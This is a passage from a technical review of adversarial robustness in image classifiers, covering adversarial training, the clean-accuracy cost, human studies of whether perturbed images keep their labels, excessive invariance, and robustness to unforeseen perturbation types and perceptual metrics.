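Huang and colleagues train the classifier on the diffusion model's images and also use the model itself as a teacher. As a diffusion model removes noise from a picture, its internal activity represents what the picture shows. During adversarial training, they reward the classifier when its internal activity on the attacked image resembles the diffusion model's activity on a slightly noisy copy of the original. The developer can discard the diffusion model afterwards, so classifying an image takes no extra computation. This method raised the robust accuracy of a smaller vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%, and that of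 a convolutional network on ImageNet from 54.34% to 56.42%. Clean accuracy improved in both cases. When the teacher was instead a network that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was lower than with no teacher, so the benefit depends on the teacher having been trained to generate images.

Using a diffusion model's features without adversarial training is less promising. Yagoda and colleagues built a classifier this way, but Huang and colleagues found that its robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages over the classifier's random noise.

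The highest ImageNet score is 62.12%, which Amini and colleagues got by adding MeanSparse to a large transformer. They measured it with AutoAttack, so it may be too high for the same reason as their CIFAR scores. The network they started from scored 59.56%, which is the safer figure.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would be on the same unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives their average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

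| Test | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar or identical architecture | Against an identical architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since some of those ordinary models have better architectures or learned from very large outside collections of images. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but about half of the matches are approximate, because Bunzel used a related network when nobody had published an ordinary version of the robust one. Using only exact matches reduces the loss on CIFAR-100, slightly increases it on CIFAR-10, and changes nothing on ImageNet,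 where every match was already exact. Dropping the approximate matches also changes which models are averaged (only 10 of 38 remain on CIFAR-100), so the differences between the last two columns do not isolate the effect of approximate matching.

The matched figures may also be biased in the opposite direction, understating the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Many of the robust networks were trained on millions of generated images, while the published scores for ordinary networks generally come from training on the original set. An ordinary network trained with the same extra images might do better.

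The averages also include models dating back to 2018, and the newest ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about 6 points below the best ordinary model. They still misclassify about 6 images in 100, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary model. The ten most robust models trail by 21 points on CIFAR-100 and by 13 on ImageNet.

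### Whether the two can be reconciled

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic, because a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The losses Bunzel measured do not refute this, since they show only what training has produced so far. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, for example, such a classifier always exists, but a learner with one example cannot find it.

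Adding data is a better test of whether clean and robust accuracy conflict. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the task itself forces a choice between the two, so more examples would not help. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images raised the smaller network's robust accuracy by 9 points and its clean accuracy by more than 6, from 84.55% to 91.13%. At least that much of the loss came from a lack of data rather than a conflict in the task.

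With the training data held fixed, raising robust accuracy can still lower clean accuracy somewhat. Using a million generated images, Wang and colleagues varied the weight that TRADES gives to keeping the answer stable. Raising it from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12%. Raising it to 8 lowered both.

How researchers define robustness also affects its trade-off with accuracy, as Pang and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Their best network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 89.01% and a robust accuracy of 63.35%. Wang and colleagues later matched that robust accuracy with a smaller network and a clean accuracy about two points higher, using better generated images and the ordinary TRADES loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training photographs per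 class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, even Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of only 82.45%, more than 13 points below the best ordinary model.

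## When the change alters what humans see

Robust accuracy scores and adversarial training both rely on label preservation, the assumption that people would give every altered image within the budget its original label. Most researchers take this for granted, but several have tested it on people.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for only 63 to 71 milliseconds each. Random high-contrast patterns immediately followed each photograph to limit how long the brain could process it. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the eye would blur it. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, eight times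 the usual limit for ImageNet.

Any perturbation might cause mistakes simply by making the picture noisier, so as a control the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. This flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

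In another test, both answers were wrong. People might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbation had pushed them towards that class.

Elsayed and colleagues assumed that changes of this size do not alter an image's true class, and found that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. But Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the test with cats and dogs and found that people still got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. They acknowledge that changes this large may simply hide parts of the picture that people need.

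### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered copies of the same photograph and could look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat.

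With changes of only two steps, people chose the copy that the attack had made more like the class named in the question, such as cat, 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four sizes of change, people's choices in this experiment were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. People chose differently between the same two images when the question changed, so they were not just picking the less distorted copy. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that most people felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

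When people classified single images, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps. The assumption that the changes preserve the label therefore held for most of these images. Some of the patterns that networks use also affect human judgement, but far too weakly to make people mistake an omelette for a cat.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess a machine's wrong answer. In the first of eight experiments, people saw synthetic patterns that a network had classified as objects such as bagels and pinwheels. Given the network's label and a random alternative, they chose the network's label 74% of the time.

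Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much weaker agreement in some of the other experiments. For handwritten digits with altered pixels, people matched the machine's wrong answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. They also retested ten of the synthetic patterns with four labels that all suited the pattern's colours or shapes. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People had apparently used rough visual cues to rule out unlikely labels in the earlier test. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, so their results provide little evidence about changes that small.

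### Images made with robust networks

Attacks on robust networks affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, adversarially trained an ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 3, then used PGD to alter photographs with budgets up to 30 and sometimes higher. Online, 119 people viewed the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and classified them as one of nine kinds of animal.

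At a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by guessing. Images made with an ordinary network at the same budget had very little effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not require an extremely short glimpse, though even the longest viewing time was under a second.

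This difference probably arises because robust networks ignore many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. An attacker has to change other features, which are more often ones that people use too. When a defence works, it can therefore be less safe for tests of it to assume that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged.

However, the experiment's ℓ2 budget of 30 was large, ten times the budget used to train the network. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, it moves each value by about 20 of the 255 steps. The chance that people chose the intended animal had already passed 10% at a budget of about 9, or roughly six steps per value. To make as many errors as a similar robust network, people still needed a change about twice as large. The experiment shows that budgets cannot grow very far without changing what people see, but it does not test the smaller budgets used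 on standard leaderboards.

### Invalid images in the standard test

Bartoldson and colleagues tested one of those standard budgets. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 7,371 of 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. They asked three members of their own team to classify the other 2,629 altered images, with no time limit. Each person chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also had GPT-4 evaluate the same images.

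The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid. Another 727 were invalid adversarial images, which stay within the budget but no longer show their original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges made the same wrong choice as the network. A cat might now look like a bird. The other invalid images were too unclear to classify.

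These invalid images make up about 28% of the network's errors. The other 72% are still failures by a human standard, because at least some of the judges could still see the original class. Excluding the 727 invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score 90.46% on the whole test, close to the ceiling that their scaling law predicts for networks. But nobody showed people the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. The estimate assumes that people would get every one of them right. If h is the average number of the remaining images that a person classified correctly, then

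(7,371 + h)/10,000 = 0.9046,

so h is about 1,675. The three people therefore got about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images right.

Some of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack, because some of these tiny pictures are hard to recognise even unaltered. They later classified the original images too. Their accuracy on the altered ones was about 25% lower, so their accuracy on the originals must have been below 90%.

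The 90.46% figure also does not measure human robustness, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, because AutoAttack had optimised the images against their network and not against people. An attack that searched directly for human errors might cause many more of them. Similarly, GPT-4 classified 44% of the difficult images correctly, but this does not show that it is more robust than the network, since nobody had attacked GPT-4.

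The study used only three people, all from the research team, and one network. Attacking a different network would produce different images, perhaps with a different share of invalid ones. If the results of Gaziv and colleagues extend to CIFAR-10, that share may grow as networks become more robust. A plateau in robust accuracy would then be weaker evidence that networks still make mistakes people would not.

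### Ignoring changes that matter

Invalid images make a model look worse than it is if it changes its answer when people would. A model can also wrongly keep its old answer when the right answer has changed, which researchers call excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this error on both MNIST and ImageNet in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's internal activity.

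Adversarial training can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier gives the same answer to every image. No perturbation can change its answer, but it also ignores everything that distinguishes one class from another.

They also describe a less absurd example, a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This protects it from most small changes. But an attacker can draw a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.45, which people can see but the classifier erases. This can make a 1 and a 4 identical to the classifier. Mądry and colleagues' robust digit network had also learned to use thresholds.

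*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why no single budget can prevent both kinds of error. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. Under the usual ways of measuring size, some harmless changes are larger than ε*(x). If the training budget is below ε*(x), the model may still react to those harmless changes. If the budget is above ε*(x), training teaches the model to ignore a change that matters.

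Goodfellow's 4 and 9 were closer together in ℓ2 distance than a 4 and a noisy copy of it that still looked like a 4. A network that keeps calling the 4 a 4 under every ℓ2 change as large as that noise must therefore also call the 9 a 4, even though humans see a 9.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

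### Digits that people relabel

To find such errors, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and looked for a similar training digit from another class. They rotated and shifted the training digit to match the test digit as closely as possible, then moved the test digit's pixels towards the training digit's, within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

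Forty people judged the results. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of digits and the handmade changes on 88%. At 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues had used for MNIST, the success rates were 21% and 26%.

The researchers gave these images to a classifier from another team, which had proved that the classifier would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, the classifier's labels matched people's about 60% of the time (63% in the paper's detailed results). A standard test would have scored it at 96% on the same images, because such a test counts the original label as correct. On the handmade digits, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing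 would.

The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep its answer. People had changed theirs.

Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. The table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people on digits that people had relabelled.

| Digit classifier | Unaltered digits | Relabelled digits, budget 0.3 | Relabelled digits, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 33% | 51% |
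| Adversarially trained with PGD at 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that uses black-and-white pixels | 99% | 0% | 8% |

The table includes only changes that altered people's answers. Agreement is lower at the smaller budget because a smaller change is less likely to alter any classifier's answer. Each figure comes from a few dozen images at most, but the undefended network did best at both budgets. When the researchers trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, vulnerability to these images rose with the budget, and was already higher than in an undefended network at budgets below 0.1. A network trained at 0.2 also kept the same answer after meaningful changes of 0.3 and more, although its resistance to harmless changes would not normally extend that far above 0.2.

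Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains only neat, centred, upright digits. A network can score well on the test with rules that fail on less typical digits. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 within MNIST, and small changes to the image hardly affect this count, but people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

The digit experiments used changes about ten times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so they do not show how common excessive invariance is in photographs at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and they also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of only 19. When an object is small, an attacker can replace it without changing much of the picture.

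### What the copied label teaches

If people still see the original object, the copied label is right, and training teaches the network to ignore a change that should not matter. The human study suggests this is the usual case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

If the altered image is ambiguous, the copied label is too certain. Suppose six in ten people see a horse and four see a dog. With the label "horse", the loss keeps falling as the network's probability for "horse" approaches 100%, so training rewards more confidence than the image justifies.

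If the changed horse now looks like a dog, training the network to label it "horse" teaches a mistake. The loss is about 3.0 for a network that gives "horse" a probability of 5% and about 0.05 for one that still gives it 95%, so training encourages excessive invariance. Bartoldson and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 horse that could pass for either a horse or a dog after a ten-step PGD attack of the kind used in training. They did not measure how often this happens.

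A network that has become too invariant keeps the original label on the altered image. Neither its training nor a standard test will correct this, because its loss is low and the test counts its answer as correct.

### Smaller budgets, human checks and graded labels

A smaller budget is the easiest remedy, since it excludes many of the changes that alter what people see and requires no new labels. But it also excludes larger harmless changes, which an attacker could still use. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others, so one smaller budget would not suit every image. A separate budget for each image would avoid this, but somebody would have to find out how much each image can change before people see something different.

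Some researchers keep the large budget and change the training. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan try to make the network's predictions follow the human label even when a perturbation changes that label. They report better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16/255. But any test at the larger budget that copies the original labels may count some correct answers as errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting digits during training made robust networks agree with people more often, though networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

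Human checks address the problem directly and are practical for testing. Each person in Bartoldson and colleagues' study classified 5,258 images, counting both versions of each picture. But checking only the images a network got wrong is not enough. Removing the invalid ones can only raise the network's score, and the check misses any images on which the network kept its old answer when the correct label had changed. A fairer check would also include a sample of the answers marked correct and images altered specifically to change the human label.

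Having people check the millions of altered images in a training run would be far too expensive. Developers could have people check a small sample, use the results to choose a limit on the size of the change, and copy the original labels only to images altered within that limit.

Graded labels would suit the ambiguous images best. If six in ten people see a horse and four see a dog, the training target becomes 60% "horse" and 40% "dog". With p as the network's probability for "horse" and the rest on "dog", the loss is

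−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The network then learns to be as uncertain as people are. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* gives some support for this approach. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses the boundaries between a network's classes to generate images that different people label differently, and reports that limited data on human choices was enough to align networks with this variation. That is evidence that one label can misrepresent what people see, but not a test of graded labels in adversarial training. Graded labels also need several judgements per image, so developers would have to reserve them for the small share of images on which people are likely to disagree.

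## Whether robustness extends to changes the model was not trained on

People still see a cat when somebody tilts the photograph, tints it or saves it at low quality, though each of these can change the pixels by more than the usual limits in adversarial training. If adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on the wrong information, it should also help against changes like these, even when none of them appeared in training. If it only corrects the kind of error its training attack finds, it should help only against the kind of change that attack makes.

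A fairer test of whether robustness extends to a new kind of change is to compare the network with one trained directly on that change. Accuracy alone is not enough, because some changes are harder to resist than others. A generally robust network would do about as well as the directly trained one, even on kinds of change it was not trained on. Extra training on one kind of change would not make it worse at others, and an attacker who mixed several kinds would find few additional errors.

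### Pixel budgets and rotations

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual size, which let an attacker move each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to four steps, or 12,288 steps in total. Their ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, was set at 2,000 steps. An attacker could use it up by moving seven values across their full range and an eighth value most of the way.

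| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack | Under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Some robustness transferred in each direction, but much more from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. A developer who tested only one direction could have concluded that robustness transfers well or that it transfers poorly, depending on which direction they tested.

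The ℓ∞-trained network did worse on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. It classified about 9% of images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts scored about 83% on them and 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

For the network trained on both, the researchers generated every type of attack for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a rotation. Attacks that mixed the two, for example by using half of each budget (15 degrees of rotation plus two steps per pixel value), reduced accuracy to 56.0%. The method needs more computation for each type of attack added, and it does not cover types the developer has not thought of.

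### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some tasks force a choice between resisting ℓ∞ attacks and resisting ℓ1 attacks. They used the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones (10,000 in the earlier example). An ℓ∞ attacker moving every feature by 0.06 reverses the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can move the strong feature from +1 to −1, but would need a budget of 600 to reverse the weak ones.

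After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive example's strong feature usually indicates "positive" and its weak features "negative". A negative example after the ℓ1 attack looks exactly the same, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two. Its accuracies under these two attacks therefore always add up to 100%. A classifier that scores 95% under one scores 5% under the other, and no classifier's average accuracy across the two is better than guessing.

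A similar proof covers rotations. If the features form a grid, a small shift can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist such shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but it then depends entirely on weak features, which the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

How far this proof applies to photographs depends on what people see. If the strong feature is the visible shape of a mug, an ℓ1 attack that reverses it has changed the picture, and the classifier should change its answer. The proof therefore does not rule out robustness to every change that people ignore. The conflict between attacks was also smaller on CIFAR-10 than in the proof. A network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks came within about five points of the 66.2% that a single network could reach if there were no conflict. Both versions of this joint training reached 100% accuracy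 on the training images, so some of the shortfall may come from having too few images, as it does with a single type of attack.

Robustness to several attacks at once was harder to achieve on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together classified only 52.4% of digits correctly under the worst of the three. This was partly because the network had learned gradient masking against the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

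### Attacks that nobody trained on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tried a wider range of changes on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It used an ℓ1 attack, an attack that warps the image smoothly, and one that alters the frequencies stored in a JPEG file. Three other attacks add fog, snowflakes and striped noise, respectively. Gradient descent adjusts the details of each change, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to push the network towards a wrong class.

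The score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. Each accuracy is summed over six strengths of the attack, and the score is the first sum divided by the second, times 100. If a network gets 40% at every strength and the best accuracy is 80%, it scores 50. The last column averages this score over the six attacks, none of which the networks in the table were trained on.

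| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on small ℓ2 changes more than tripled the score on attacks as different as warping and snow, which is hard to explain if adversarial training only fixes individual errors. Fog was the only attack it did not help much against. But the score was only about half of what specialists achieve, and adding ℓ∞ attacks to training doubled the computation for a gain of 0.2. The ℓ1 part of the score may also be too high, since Tramèr and Boneh found that the optimisation method behind that attack performed poorly.

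In the rows for ℓ∞ training, raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score on ℓ∞ attacks by 17 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by about 5 points. A developer who ran only the usual test of ℓ∞ robustness would have chosen the network that was less robust to unforeseen attacks.

An earlier study by the same group, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found a stronger version of this effect. Training on large warps improved accuracy against them but lowered it against every other attack tested. The study also explains that a test needs many sizes of change, since at small sizes a network can seem to resist a new attack merely because the attack is weak.

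The problem also occurs in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which makes small changes throughout the input, with MalGuise, an attack that makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise.

### A learned measure of visible difference

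A developer could try to train on every change that people fail to notice, instead of adding more attacks to the list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* by replacing the pixel budget with LPIPS, a learned distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images.

Suppose that, at one position in the original image, two of the network's internal channels have the values 3 and 4. LPIPS rescales them to a combined length of 1, giving 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image produces 4 and 3, these become 0.8 and 0.6, which is a distance of about 0.28 from the original pair. If it produces 6 and 8, the rescaled values are the same as the original's, so the distance is zero. The full measure rescales the values at every position in several layers, adjusts for the size of each layer, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two images' resulting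 lists.

To check LPIPS against human sight, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgements from online workers. Each worker saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another image, and said whether the two images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. ℓ2 distance did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

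Perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max objective but lets the attacker make any change whose LPIPS distance d from the original is at most ε. The attacker maximises

(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ·max(0, d − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, an image at a distance of 0.7 has a penalty of 2, so exceeding the limit helps the attack only if it raises the wrong class's lead by more than 2. During training, λ increases from 1 to 10 over each attack. The distance can come from a separate network or from the classifier being trained.

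The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack shifts colours across the whole image. The "Any of five" column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks in the earlier columns.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | Spatial | JPEG | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Any of five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
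| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 37.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 41.0% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 51.3% | 53.0% | 37.7% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet its accuracy against all of them together was more than twice that of the next best network. By contrast, recolouring training protected the network against colour shifts and almost nothing else. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training scored 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for training directly on several attacks at once, though its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. A version that measured distance with the classifier itself lost less than two points of clean accuracy and scored 21.9%.

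In the last column, the full perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4%, although that network had trained on a faster version of the same attack. Its resistance to the five narrower attacks therefore does not extend to every change within the perceptual limit, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the changes that defeat it as imperceptible.

### Attacking the measure

LPIPS is meant to help make models robust to adversarial changes, but it comes from a neural network, so such changes can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets containing an original image and two distorted copies, where people had unanimously picked one copy as closer to the original. They then altered that copy until the measure ranked it as the more distant.

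With changes of at most about four of the 255 steps, PGD reversed the ranking given by LPIPS, a learned measure, in 78% of the cases where LPIPS had agreed with people. Changing a single pixel of these 64-by-64 images was enough to reverse it in 82%. On ordinary distortions, plain ℓ2 distance agreed with people less often than LPIPS did (79.7% of the time against 92.4%), but PGD reversed the ℓ2 ranking in only 24% of cases.

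If LPIPS assigns a large distance to an invisible change, that change exceeds the limit used in adversarial training, so the classifier never trains on it. If LPIPS instead assigns a small distance to images that look different to people, the attacker could change an image enough to alter its true label. Laidlaw and colleagues' study provides some check on this second error, because people also judged images made by the perceptual attacks.

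Newer learned measures, such as DreamSim, are also vulnerable to attack. In *LipSim* (2023), an attack with a small ℓ2 budget raised the average DreamSim distance between images that look identical from 0 to 0.6. *LipSim* proposes a measure with provable limits on such errors, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a more robust version of LPIPS. A developer who uses a learned measure to define the budget therefore has to make that measure robust first, which is a version of the original problem of making a model robust to small changes.

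### More data without adversarial training

A network trained on enough images might be robust to irrelevant changes without any adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered colours, laid patterned masks over photographs, manipulated objects, added noise and blur, and used artistic versions of the same subjects. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

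Each tenfold increase in training images went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower. But models trained on more images also tend to be larger, so the researchers fitted both factors together:

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46·log₁₀(images) − 12.53·log₁₀(weights).

For a model of fixed size, increasing the training set from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the failure rate by about two percentage points, while making the model ten times larger would lower it by 12.5. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of test images, while models trained on about 22 billion did slightly worse. The finished models being compared differ in many other ways, so the formula describes a pattern but does not isolate causes.

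Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on masked photographs. It then handled masks with new shapes but not masks in new colours. Six people classified photographs under one of the most damaging masks, and their accuracy was above 93% at every opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people classified correctly.

None of these tests used the gradient to search for a model's errors, and large datasets help less when an attacker does. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on about a billion images scored 19.0 on the unforeseen attacks, while the same design trained without those images scored 13.4. On ℓ∞ attacks, the extra images raised the score only from 2.5 to 3.0. Varying the training images again helped more than adding to them. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised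 a smaller network's score on the unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks still scored more than twice as high as AugMix.

Large datasets look more useful as a starting point for adversarial training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, training method and small dataset. Every network was trained further on ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and then tested on clean images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on ordinary noise, blur and weather effects. The best overall was a convolutional network pretrained without attacks on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five tests. On two of the datasets, the best networks exceeded 80% on every test.

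The same study calls robustness more uniform when networks that rank high on one test also rank high on the others. Large networks did best by this measure, with an average correlation of 0.85 against 0.61 for small ones. But the accuracies themselves are better evidence, because a group of networks could have a correlation of 1 even if all of them did well on ℓ∞ attacks and badly on ℓ1 attacks, as long as they ranked in the same order on both. The measure also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a strict trade-off between two kinds of robustness would count as uniform.

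### How close current models come

Perceptual training comes closest to general robustness. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy under each attack was a large share of that of a specialist network trained on that attack: 92% for ℓ2 attacks, 81% for ℓ∞, 79% for spatial, 71% for JPEG and 65% for recolouring. The perceptually trained network had trained on none of these attacks, which suggests that the choice of changes to train on limits transfer at least as much as adversarial training itself does.

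The other two requirements are further from being met. Training harder on ℓ∞ changes or warps made networks worse at resisting other changes, and mixed attacks found errors that separate ones had missed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger networks and ensembles as limited, and the last two as too computationally demanding for practical use. Adversarial training reduces a network's dependence on some of the information that people ignore, including some that the training attack never changed, but a network whose accuracy drops to 2.4% under a broader search still depends on a great deal of that information.

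## Whether robust models draw the same category boundaries as humans

A network could ignore every change that people ignore and still disagree with them about which images show a cat. Adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around its training photographs, and most possible images lie much further away. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that it also makes the network classify these distant images more like people do.

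### Gradients that people can interpret

The first sign came from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows the parts of an image that affect the answer most. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as pictures after only scaling and clipping them. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones.

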